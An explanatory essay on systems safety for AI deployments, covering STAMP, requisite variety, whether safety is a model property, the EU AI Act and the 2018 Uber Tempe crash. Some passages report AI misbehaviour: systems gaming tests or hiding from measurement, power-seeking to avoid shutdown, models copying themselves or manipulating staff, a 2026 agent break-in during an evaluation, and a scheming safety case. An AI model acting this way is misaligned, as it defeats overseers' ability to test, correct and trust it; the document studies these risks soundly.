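# AI systems in organisations: what the model alone does and does not explain

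## Components, systems and how accidents arise

An artificial intelligence model is a mathematical function with many parameters, which a computer has adjusted using examples until the function produces useful outputs. Companies, hospitals and governments now use such models widely, alongside programs that feed them text or images, staff who act on their outputs, managers who set targets, suppliers and regulators. When something goes wrong, investigators have to determine how much of it the model explains. Safety engineers faced the same question about valves, autopilots and nurses long before anyone deployed a language model. Many of them concluded that accidents come from the way parts interact and from how well people control that interaction, so studying one part is not enough to determine whether the whole is safe. Their argument uses a few terms and results from systems theory, the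 study of how interacting parts behave as a whole.

A railway company might let passengers claim refunds for late trains through a chat window. The *model* is the trained network alone, which takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot look up a train or pay anybody. The *harness* is the program around the model. It places the company's refund rules in front of the passenger's message, fetches the booking, gives the model a tool for issuing payments and passes on the reply. If the harness lets the model take a series of steps, such as finding the train, checking the ticket and sending the money, the two together form an *agent*. The *AI system* includes the model and the harness, the timetable data, the clerks who handle disputed claims, the procedure for choosing which claims they check, and the company so far as its decisions shape any of these. The *organisation* is the whole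 company, including the departments and budgets that mostly concern trains. *Infrastructure* is what the company relies on but shares with others, such as the mobile network and the banks' payment system. An outage there stops the refunds even if nobody at the company has changed anything.

Writers disagree about how far an AI system extends. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, counts technical artefacts, human agents and institutions. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, also include individual incentives, cultural beliefs and political-economic forces. That boundary leaves nothing out, so it is a poor guide to what to inspect. Dobbe’s more practical rule is that the system includes the conditions behind accidents over which its designers have some control. He takes this rule from Nancy Leveson, an MIT aeronautics professor whose work most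 of this field draws on. Under it, the refund system includes the clerks' workload but not the storm that delayed the trains.

### Losses, hazards and emergent properties

Leveson, in *Safety-III*, defines safety as freedom from losses that the stakeholders find unacceptable. Such a loss could be a death, a leak of private data or a wrongful refusal. Passengers and shareholders may well disagree about which losses are unacceptable, and no engineering method removes that disagreement.

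A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. In the refund example, one hazard is that valid claims close without any clerk having seen them. This leads to a loss if the passenger gives up, but not if the passenger complains and a clerk reopens the claim. The company cannot control how persistent its passengers are, but it can control whether claims close unseen, so engineers target the hazard rather than the loss directly. The distinction is not always clear in practice. *Safety-III* itself lists wrong-site surgery among the hazards of healthcare, although the patient has already suffered a loss.

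An *emergent property* is a property of a whole system that depends on how the parts interact and cannot be determined from any part alone. Safety is the standard example. Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, points out that examining a single valve cannot show whether a plant is acceptably safe, and that a claim about the "safety of the valve" is meaningless without knowing where the valve is used. The American social scientist Herbert Simon made a more modest claim in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), that even for someone who knows the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction, inferring the properties of the whole is "not a trivial matter". An engineer with complete knowledge of every part and every interaction might manage it, but the data sheet of one valve does not contain enough information.

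### Reliability is a different property

In Leveson's view, the most common mistake is to treat safety and reliability as the same thing. Her example in *Safety-III* is a gun. If someone fires it in a desert with nobody around for hundreds of miles, pointing it away from themselves, the gun works as it should and no one is harmed. Firing the same gun in a crowded mall is unsafe, even though the gun is just as reliable there.

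Leveson concludes that safety depends on context while reliability does not. That is slightly too strong, since her 2004 paper defines *reliability* as the probability that a part will satisfy its specification over time and under given conditions, and a gun full of sand may well jam. But the conditions in a specification concern how the part works, and do not normally include who is standing in front of it. An unreliable part can also be the safer one, as a gun that jams on every shot would be in the mall. This supports the rule that Dobbe takes from Leveson, that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

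An accident at a batch chemical reactor in England, which Leveson retells in her 2004 paper, is harder to blame on a failed component than the example of the gun in a mall, where a sceptic could say that the reckless person failed. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to the condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all its controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day, a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents went into the atmosphere.

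Every component did what its specification required. Freezing the controls is a reasonable response at most moments in such a plant, which weakens the objection that the instruction to freeze made the software faulty. Freezing was dangerous in the short interval between adding the catalyst and opening the water valve. Testing the program against its requirements could not have revealed that interval, because the program would have passed.

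Suppose that the refund system has twenty parts, that each works 99.9% of the time, and that they fail independently. The probability that all twenty are working at once is 0.999²⁰, or about 0.98. At least one part is therefore down roughly 2% of the time, which is useful to know when planning repairs. The figure does not measure harm that occurs while every part is working, as in the reactor accident.

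The assumption that failures are independent also needs checking. Two safeguards that each fail once in a thousand uses will both fail once in a million if their failures are independent. But if both rely on a power supply that fails once in ten thousand uses, they will fail together at least that often, which is a hundred times the rate calculated by assuming independence. Kroll and colleagues complain that organisations often multiply small probabilities in this way, get an even smaller one and then ignore the risk, which gives them a false sense of control.

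Adding a backup component does not always help. Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its computer-based control system to protect against software errors. All the software problems in its flight tests came from the extra system that managed the duplication, which was much more complex than the control software itself.

### When studying the parts is enough

Testing components is still useful, and much of engineering consists of doing it, usually with good results. According to Simon's 1962 paper, it works when a system has *near-decomposability*, meaning that the interactions inside the parts are much stronger than the interactions between them.

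He illustrates it with heat in a building. The outside walls insulate perfectly, the walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is almost uniform throughout the building.

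Let *r*ᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* for each degree of difference between them. This rate is zero where two cubicles share no wall, large where they share a partition inside a room, and small where a room wall separates them. If the rates are arranged in a square grid, with cubicles of the same room next to each other, the large ones form blocks along the diagonal and all those outside the blocks are below some small value ε. In any system with a grid like this, each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run its behaviour depends on them only in an aggregate way.

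Someone predicting how temperatures will even out between the cubicles of one room this afternoon can therefore ignore the rest of the building. Predicting the room's temperature next week requires the average temperature of each of the other rooms, but not the temperatures of individual cubicles.

Near-decomposability also reduces the work of checking interactions. Among *n* parts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten parts have 45 pairs and a hundred parts have 4,950. If the hundred parts fall into ten groups of ten with weak links between the groups, each group can be treated as a whole when checking how it interacts with the others. That leaves 450 pairs of parts within groups and 45 pairs of groups, a total of 495, which is a tenth of the original number. Without weak links, there is no such reduction. Counting pairs also understates the problem, because the reactor accident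 required three things to coincide (an oil alarm, fresh catalyst and a cooling flow that had only just begun to rise), and a hundred parts contain 161,700 possible triples.

Simon thought that organisations generally meet the condition. Most people in a firm deal with a small number of superiors, subordinates and colleagues, so departmental boundaries act like the walls between the rooms. At the refund desk, an engineer can study the refund system by itself for weeks at a time if the fares department announces new ticket types in a monthly memo. But if the fares database feeds the harness directly, a wrong entry can cause wrongful refusals a minute later. The departments are the same, but the *coupling* between them, meaning how quickly and directly a disturbance in one part reaches the others, is much tighter. Leveson wrote in a 2004 paper that software generally tightens coupling, because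 it lets engineers build more integrated systems in which a disruption in one place has effects far away.

Simon wrote that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, though such systems are not rare in nature. One of his own examples is awkward, because consumption in an economy is strongly linked to most other sectors. A later essay, *Simon on complexity* (2013), calls his account of social life significantly incomplete because he never incorporated the assumptions of complex adaptive systems theory, which models how people and groups adapt to one another. This criticism concerns how often real organisations are nearly decomposable, not the mathematics. For a particular AI deployment, tracing its connections would show whether it meets the condition.

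### What a controller needs

Where the parts do interact strongly, a person or mechanism must keep the interactions within bounds. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early theorist of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worked out a limit on how well any controller can do this. He presents it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) as a game. One player picks a disturbance, the controller sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. Ashby adds the condition that the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different outcomes. A small table, simpler than his, can show what follows from this condition.

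| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | m | n |
| 2 | m | k | p |
| 3 | n | p | k |
| 4 | p | n | m |

If the controller wants the outcome *k* every time, it can answer disturbance 1 with α, disturbance 2 with β and disturbance 3 with γ. Each column contains only one *k*, so the fourth disturbance must lead to a different outcome. In general, the number of different outcomes cannot fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby's own table has nine disturbances and three responses, so at least three outcomes must remain, though the best possible play in that table leaves five.

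Ashby calls the number of distinct possibilities *variety* and usually measures it in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. This is the *law of requisite variety*:

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

The variety of the outcomes (V_O) is at least the variety of the disturbances (V_D) minus the variety of the controller's responses (V_R). To hold the outcome at one acceptable value, V_O must be zero, so V_R must be at least as large as V_D. This means the controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to counter. Ashby's example is a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in distance and exposure, who needs a camera with at least twenty settings if all the negatives are to match. The controller must also find out which disturbance it faces, and Ashby shows that its capacity to regulate therefore cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication.

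The popular version of the law, as many responses as disturbances, does not hold everywhere. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, gives the counterexample of a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment by means of just two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements. Some systems absorb part of the variety without any response from the controller, and the two authors subtract a further term K for this buffering:

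V_O ≥ V_D − V_R − K

At the railway company, the clerk who reviews the agent's decisions can only approve or refuse them, and twenty kinds of problem reach the desk. If each kind needed its own response, in Ashby's sense, two responses would leave at least ten different results, most of them presumably wrong. However, refusal may be the right response to many kinds of invalid claim, so the condition behind the law doesn't always hold and the law gives no firm number here. It still suggests remedies. Telling the clerk to be more careful changes none of the law's three terms, but the company can change each of them. It can give the clerk more responses, such as stopping all payments or correcting the fares data. It can reduce the disturbances, for instance by accepting only claims with a valid ticket number. Or it can add buffering with a low cap on automatic payments, so that many different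 errors end in the same small cost.

### Chains of events and systemic explanations

Accident investigators have traditionally looked for a chain of events leading back to a root cause, such as a cracked pipe or a wrong keystroke. Prevention then means removing a link or adding a barrier. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, says most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and argues that methods such as fault tree analysis rest on assumptions about causes that are no longer complete. However, she granted in a 2004 paper that event chains work well for physical component failures and for relatively simple systems.

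Her main example of their limits is the loss of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo and then typed R into the flight management system, the computer that was providing navigation. In that computer R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Nobody disputes these two events. Leveson lists seven ways to connect them:

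- the captain, in a rush to descend, skipped the usual check by the other pilot;
- the pilot changed course without verifying the effect on the flight path;
- the approach chart gave R for Rozo, where the computer needed the four letters ROZO;
- the display gave no sign that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest;
- the airline had not trained its crews on duplicate identifiers;
- the chart maker had not told airlines that its charts and its databases differed;
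- no worldwide standard governed such databases.

Each of them completes the chain of events leading to the accident. Investigators report as the cause whichever one they stop at, and those who want somebody to blame tend to stop at the first suitable person.

A systemic explanation starts from the hazard and explains why the whole arrangement of people, rules and machines did not prevent it. All seven conditions then count as reasons. *Safety-III* even denies that root causes exist. But this approach has its own stopping problem, because almost any accident eventually leads back to budgets, laws and competition, and someone still has to decide how much of that to include. It also gives no ready way to rank the seven conditions by importance.

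Its advantage is that it identifies conditions that would have outlasted the triggering event. Before the gas disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984, cost cutting and political pressure had led to refrigeration being removed, maintenance postponed and the workforce reduced. The immediate trigger was a missing slip disk, a plate that blocks a pipe during washing. Leveson argues that something else would have set off an accident even if a worker had fitted the disk. Nobody can test this claim directly, but a similar, less severe leak the year before is some evidence for it.

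Several researchers developed the systemic view. The sociologist Barry Turner argued in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) that disasters develop over long periods in which organisations fail to notice or understand the warning signs. Charles Perrow, also a sociologist, proposed in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems with complex interactions and tight coupling will sometimes produce accidents that no one could have foreseen, however careful the operators. In 1997, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how ordinary pressure to cut costs and effort gradually moves an organisation towards the boundary of safe behaviour.

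Leveson combined these ideas with control theory in her 2004 paper on STAMP, a model that treats accidents as failures to enforce constraints on behaviour. She describes the approach at length in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), and STPA is the hazard analysis method she built on it. The cases use two of her terms. A *control structure* is the set of levels, from regulators and managers down to operators and machines, through which commands pass down and feedback passes up. A *process model* is the picture that a controller, human or machine, has of the state of the thing it controls. If the refunds manager believes that clerks see every refusal, but the harness stopped sending refusals to clerks in March, the manager's process model is wrong, and the manager's screen may not show the error.

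## Is safety a property of the model?

A better model would not have corrected the refunds manager's belief that clerks see every refusal. Some writers conclude from cases like this that safety is not a property of the model at all. Others reply that the model is sometimes exactly where the danger lies. The two sides often talk past each other, because "safety is not a model property" can mean at least four things:

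- Whether an output does harm depends on facts that the model does not have. A refund letter is harmless in a passenger's files and useful to a fraudster who forwards it to someone else.
- Harm can arise while every part meets its specification, as in the reactor accident.
- Organisations decide what a model becomes and how people use it. The railway chooses how much the refund agent may pay out and how many clerks check its decisions.
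- No knowledge of the model, however complete, would be enough to show that the whole system is safe.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. A developer might agree that no model can recognise every fraudster and still believe that enough testing would show whether a model is fit to release.

### Facts that the model does not have

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI safety is not a model property* in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil and now AI as Normal Technology. The essay is mainly about misuse, and its main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends emails that trick people into opening a harmful file or web page. In their own small tests, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to one person.

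The text of a phishing email is ordinary, perhaps saying that a project deadline is close and asking the recipient to open an attachment. The attachment does the damage, and the attacker doesn't need to show it to the model. A request for a phishing email can therefore be identical to a request for an honest one, and any rule based only on the request must treat the two alike. The model either helps the phisher or refuses to write emails, including legitimate marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, at the point where the attack arrives. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They add that a company hosting a model can learn more about an account's purpose by reviewing the hundreds of requests it has made than from any single request.

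The premise that the model sees only the email was more accurate for the chatbots of 2024 than it is for agents. An agent that researches the victim, writes the email and builds the false login page also sees the malicious part of the task. An attacker can still divide the work between several accounts, so the argument still shows that refusals have limits, but not that they achieve nothing.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that safety always depends on context. They accept that developers should train models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, because such images are wrong whatever the user does with them. They also think it makes sense to study the model itself when people rely on it for medical or legal advice. Intimate images of adults are a harder case, because the model cannot know whether the person shown has consented. Even so, they think a blanket refusal to produce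 nudes is worth the loss of legitimate uses, whereas a blanket refusal to write emails would be hard to justify.

A simple calculation shows what separates the two cases. Suppose that a share *p* of the requests that look alike come from people who intend harm. Let *H* be the harm that refusing one of those requests prevents, and *C* the cost of refusing an honest user. Refusing all of them is worthwhile if

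*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If one request in a thousand is malicious, *H* must be more than 999 times *C* to justify refusing. *H* is small for emails, since a phisher can write the text unaided or use another model. *C* is small for nude images. *H* could be large enough for help with a biological weapon to justify refusing even if malicious requests were extremely rare. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the information is already on the internet and that the hard steps are obtaining materials, culturing the pathogen and spreading it, which lowers *H*. Their judgement was about the models of early 2024 and needs to be reassessed for each new generation.

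In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or the setting around it. He objects to ruling out either in advance, and says that choosing well takes skill and careful thought. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less than the two titles suggest, because they mostly explain what makes an output harmful, while he asks where to intervene. In Leveson's example, a gun is dangerous in a mall because of the crowd, but a trigger lock would still help.

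Five years earlier, *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) had made a similar argument about fairness. Programmers are used to *abstraction*, which means describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. The paper describes five traps they can fall into when they treat fairness this way. Many of its examples concern the scores that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime.

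- The *framing trap* is failing to model the whole system in which fairness has to hold. A developer may guarantee that a score treats racial groups alike at certain thresholds, but the guarantee lapses if judges follow the score only some of the time.
- The *portability trap* is moving a tool into a setting with different needs. A definition of fairness that suits a hiring tool may be wrong for a court, and even two courts may differ.
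- The *formalism trap* is taking a formula for the full meaning of a social concept. An employer who fires someone because of their race breaks the law, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, and a measure of outcomes alone cannot tell the two apart.
- The *ripple effect trap* is overlooking how a tool changes the people around it. A score for dangerousness may lead judges to give less weight to rehabilitation, for which they have no score.
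- The *solutionism trap* is never asking whether the problem needs technology. If defendants miss hearings because they are poor, paying their bus fares might help more than predicting their absence.

The ripple effect adds to the phishing argument because it limits what a developer can achieve by giving a model more facts about its setting. If the tool changes how judges behave, facts collected before its introduction go out of date. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often any of the traps causes harm. Since nobody can model an entire society, Selbst and colleagues suggest including at least one technical element and one social element in the analysis, such as the score and the judge.

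### Harm without a faulty part

Dobbe takes seven lessons from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* and applies them to AI. Three repeat the previous section's points about reliability, event chains and software. Another is that there may be better ways than probabilities to understand and communicate risk. Operators' errors result from their work environment, so preventing them means changing that environment. Systems tend to drift towards higher risk, but managers can detect this if they look for early signs. The last lesson is that blame undermines safety, because people who fear it stop reporting problems.

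One of his examples is a model that predicts where crime will occur. Developers can test its outputs for bias, but officers still decide whom to arrest, and developers may use the resulting records to train the next version. Suppose that two districts have the same amount of crime, that police record crimes in proportion to their patrols, and that 60% of patrols go to the northern district. That district will produce 60% of the records. A model that predicts recorded crime perfectly will recommend sending 60% of patrols there again. The new records will match its prediction, so improving its accuracy on those records cannot reveal that the two districts have the same amount of crime.

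Dobbe also discusses a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing its path. American investigators found that the car's automation "was not designed to, and could not" identify the crossing lorry. They also found that its design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. A driver who was watching the road might have made up for the software's limitation, so the danger came from combining that limitation with a design that let the driver look away.

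Kroll and colleagues describe a model that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers used the past cost of a patient's treatment to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers missed this even though they had been worried about bias.

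A sceptic can call this a faulty model, because choosing what to predict is part of building one. A defender of the systems view can answer that the model met its specification and that the specification was wrong. Leveson argues, in a passage that Dobbe quotes, that nearly all serious accidents involving software come from flawed requirements. But investigators can blame the specification after any accident, so the claim that harm arises without faulty parts can be tested only if someone wrote the specification down beforehand.

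### What organisations decide

The cost-based health model also shows how a human decision determined what the model became. Kroll and colleagues look for such decisions in past disasters and list six lessons that organisations have failed to learn. The fifth is that safe components do not guarantee safe systems. The other five concern behaviour: organisations underestimate risks, reward growth over caution, are always in a rush, suppress bad news and push responsibility down to operators and users.

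An internal stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates, and the risk department then changed the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. Testing an AI model can likewise fail to prevent harm if managers release the product whatever the result.

Kroll and colleagues also give a more hopeful example. Large technology companies keep complicated services running through *site reliability engineering*, in which a team sets an "error budget", the amount of downtime it will accept. When a service exceeds its budget, the team delays new features. Managers can usually override this, but they have agreed in advance to make that difficult. The method concerns reliability, though, and a company loses money when its service is down. It may have less reason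 to restrict itself when other people bear the losses.

All this supports the claim that organisations matter, but it doesn't show how much. Kroll and colleagues chose cases that ended badly, and plenty of firms that rush their work have never had a disaster. Kroll and colleagues do acknowledge that going without an accident doesn't show that a system is safe. They also leave open whether Leveson's STAMP applies to AI systems, which developers often specify through examples instead of explicit procedures.

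Their most disputed position is that risk "from AI" is the wrong thing to ask about, whether the feared disaster is AI itself or some invention that does not yet exist. They object most strongly when this question distracts people from how parts interact in systems already in use. Their position combines a view about causes, which their evidence addresses, with a view about priorities. Systems theory does not settle whether researchers should study present harms before future ones. An engineer could also apply STAMP to a laboratory that is training a dangerous model, since the laboratory has possible losses, people in control and feedback that may fail to reach them.

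### Harm before deployment

Korzekwa (2023) makes the case for worrying about that laboratory in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*. He writes that many proposals for regulating AI follow the pattern used for ordinary products, in which a company builds something, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. This is reasonable for a car, because a faulty brake line does not endanger the public until the car is on the road. But a sufficiently capable AI system could do harm while its developers are still training or testing it, for example by copying itself to other computers or manipulating the staff. This was largely a prediction when he wrote it, but the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, covered in a later section, happened during an evaluation.

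His other argument is that behaviour in tests is a poor guide to behaviour after release, and he collects examples of systems that passed for the wrong reasons:

- Programs evolved to classify images scored far better than expected, because the images came from two databases of different speeds and the programs were timing how long each one took to load.
- A simulated robot hand, trained on human judgements of whether it had grasped an object, learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it.
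- A researcher tried to remove digital organisms that copied themselves faster than their parents, by measuring each mutant in a separate test environment. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves while it lasted.

These are anecdotes, and the first comes from a comment on an internet forum. They show that a system can pass a test without having the property being tested, but not how often large language models do so. Korzekwa himself says that rules modelled on product safety may be useful alongside other rules.

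His first argument counts against anyone who waits for deployment before asking about safety, but context still matters, because a laboratory has staff, network connections and access controls that affect what a model in training can do. His second argument helps neither side much. If tests mislead, developers know less about their models than they think, but the missing knowledge is about the model rather than the hospital or bank that will use it.

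Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, add that a capable model may have the same dispositions in every setting. A tendency to gather resources or hide its actions would appear wherever the model was used, whether in a hospital, a bank or the refund desk. One theoretical reason to expect some tendencies to be this general is a 2021 mathematical result, cited by Korzekwa. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that in many environments the best strategy for most goals involves gaining power, particularly when someone can shut the agent down, because an agent that has been switched off cannot pursue any goal. The result describes optimal strategies, and trained models are not optimal, so it does not show what any particular model will do.

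The alignment researchers fear a disposition inside a widely used model, which safety engineers would call a *common cause* of failure, like the shared power supply that disabled two safeguards in the previous section. If the railway used a second copy of the same model to check the refund agent, the checker might share the agent's tendencies. This gives followers of Leveson their own reason to examine models closely. The disposition would still need an opportunity to cause a failure, such as a tool for making payments, but if almost every deployment offered one, differences between deployments would matter less.

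### Upstream and downstream

McDermid, Jia and Habli, engineers at the University of York, have tried to connect the two approaches in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025). They use *upstream* safety for developers' tests of a model's general capabilities, and *downstream* safety for the older practice of assessing a product where people will use it. They imagine the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it needs limits on how hard it can press against them. In the factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, who need to switch off its autonomy before they start work and restart it from a safe distance. An upstream test of the robot's abilities would not reveal either requirement.

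Upstream work can still help. Developers might establish that a model becomes unreliable when conditions differ from its training data. A downstream engineer would then ask what that means for a particular use. If a self-driving car were taken from France to Germany, the engineer would check whether the road signs differ, whether signs that look alike mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, so that the car can read them from the same distance. McDermid and colleagues propose a combined *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. One part would cover the general model, and others would cover its adaptation to a specific purpose and the complete system in its setting.

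The authors acknowledge that turning general findings into specific hazards remains a research problem. Car makers already have a procedure for analysing a part without knowing where it will go, but the authors found it difficult to use. An electric motor might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and covering every arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose model has far more uses than a motor. Many people also use such models directly, with no engineer in between to analyse the hazards of their particular use.

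*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found the gap between the two approaches in an actual safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that one of its models could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" meant the trained network alone or also the harness, memory, tools and filters around it, nor which employees would use it and for what. They thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on the test tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the same abilities in deployment. However, they had little contact with DeepMind and did not know whether the company had used the safety case for any decision or had written it as research.

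### How European law divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, reflects both views. It gives some duties to companies that make *general-purpose models*, which can serve many uses. It gives others to the providers of *high-risk systems*, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, and to the *deployers* who use them. In the refund example, the model provider might be a large AI company and the deployer would be the railway, although ordinary refunds would probably not count as high-risk.

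| Who | Main duties | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose models | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright and summarise the training data. For the most capable models, also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. | Apply since August 2025 to newly released models |
| Providers of high-risk systems | Manage risks over the system's lifetime, check the quality of data, make human oversight possible, and show that the system meets the requirements before selling it. | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
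| Deployers of high-risk systems | Follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. | Postponed to the same dates |

The postponement came in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. For now, the duties in force fall mainly on the makers of models, while those for the people closest to the hazards have not yet taken effect. The Act's bans on certain uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, are an exception and have applied since February 2025.

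Even once the postponed duties apply, oversight may achieve less than the law intends. Dobbe, writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal, reports other researchers' warning that human oversight can become a rubber stamp, with front-line staff taking the blame for failures they have little control over.

### What would count as evidence

Researchers could test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about missing facts by asking a model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, first using the request alone and then with details of who is asking and how they will use the answer. A large improvement would support the claim. The claim would be weaker if refusals based on the request alone stopped most misuse while turning away few honest users.

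To show that harm occurred without a faulty part, investigators would need specifications that existed before the accident and evidence that each part met them. If they kept finding parts that had failed to meet their specifications, the obvious remedy would be better components. Showing that organisations affect safety requires comparisons, which lists of disasters cannot provide. The most useful evidence would come from several organisations that run the same model with different staffing, incentives or procedures. Similar results everywhere would suggest that these differences matter little.

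Even complete knowledge of a model is not enough to determine whether it is safe if the same unchanged model can cause a loss in one setting but not in another because of the setting. One clear example would establish this, and McDermid and colleagues' imaginary robot shows how it could happen. Refuting the claim would require showing that a model was safe in every realistic setting. That seems out of reach for safety as a whole, since even a program that outputs only numbers could cause an explosion if an engineer connected it to the wrong valve. It is more plausible for a single hazard. If a model lacked an ability that an attack requires, and no available tool could supply it, developers could rule out the model as a source of that ability without knowing who would use the model.

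To measure how much of the harm a model explains, which none of these tests would do, researchers would have to run the same set of models in several settings. If the same models did the most harm in every setting, their dispositions would be carrying over between settings, as alignment researchers expect, and testing a model in advance would be informative. If the ranking changed from one setting to the next, test results from one setting would be of little use in predicting harm in another. Researchers would also have to hide the experiment from the models, which might otherwise change their behaviour, like the organisms that stopped copying themselves whenever someone measured them.

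## The 2018 Uber test-car death in Tempe

Shortly before ten on the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. It combines the car's data with evidence about the company and the state. The case is a fair test of the systems view because the software had a real design fault, so someone could make a substantial case for blaming the technology alone.

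### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors, computers and driving software. One employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The car was travelling at 44 mph, just under the speed limit, when its radar first detected Herzberg about 350 feet ahead, 5.6 seconds before impact.

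The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and the goal the software assigned to that kind of object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along the lane. It assigned no goal to "other" objects and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using that object's earlier positions. After the first radar detection, the labels came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

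| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
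| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Herzberg was crossing the road throughout, but only the last prediction put her on a collision course. Each time her label changed, the software had only a single position and could not calculate her speed. When a label lasted long enough to show movement, the software predicted that she would move along the lane instead of across it, because of the goal it assumed she had. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Even that label might not have been enough, because the software did not assume that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk and could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone continuously under the same label.

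With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the pedestrian, whom it treated as a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than the software's limits allowed. That triggered a rule Uber called *action suppression*. For one second the software withheld emergency braking so that it could check that the danger was real and the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator. After that second, the software was allowed to brake hard only if doing so would avoid the collision altogether. Hard braking would not have done so, and 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually.

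The car was already slowing for a right turn at the next junction when it hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The Volvo's own emergency braking, which could recognise pedestrians, was off because Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands.

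The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and while the car was moving she spent 34% of the time looking towards where she had put it.

### How STAMP analyses an accident

STAMP, the accident model that Leveson proposed in 2004, starts from *safety constraints*, the conditions that keep a system out of hazardous states. One constraint in Tempe was that a test car must not approach a person unless something is ready to brake or steer away in time. *Controllers*, which may be machines, people or organisations, enforce the constraints. Each level of controllers constrains the level below through *control actions*, such as a command to brake, a staffing rule or the refusal of a permit.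 The level below sends back *feedback*, such as sensor readings, recordings of drivers or incident reports. The controller uses this feedback to update its process model, which includes predictions of how the thing it controls will respond.

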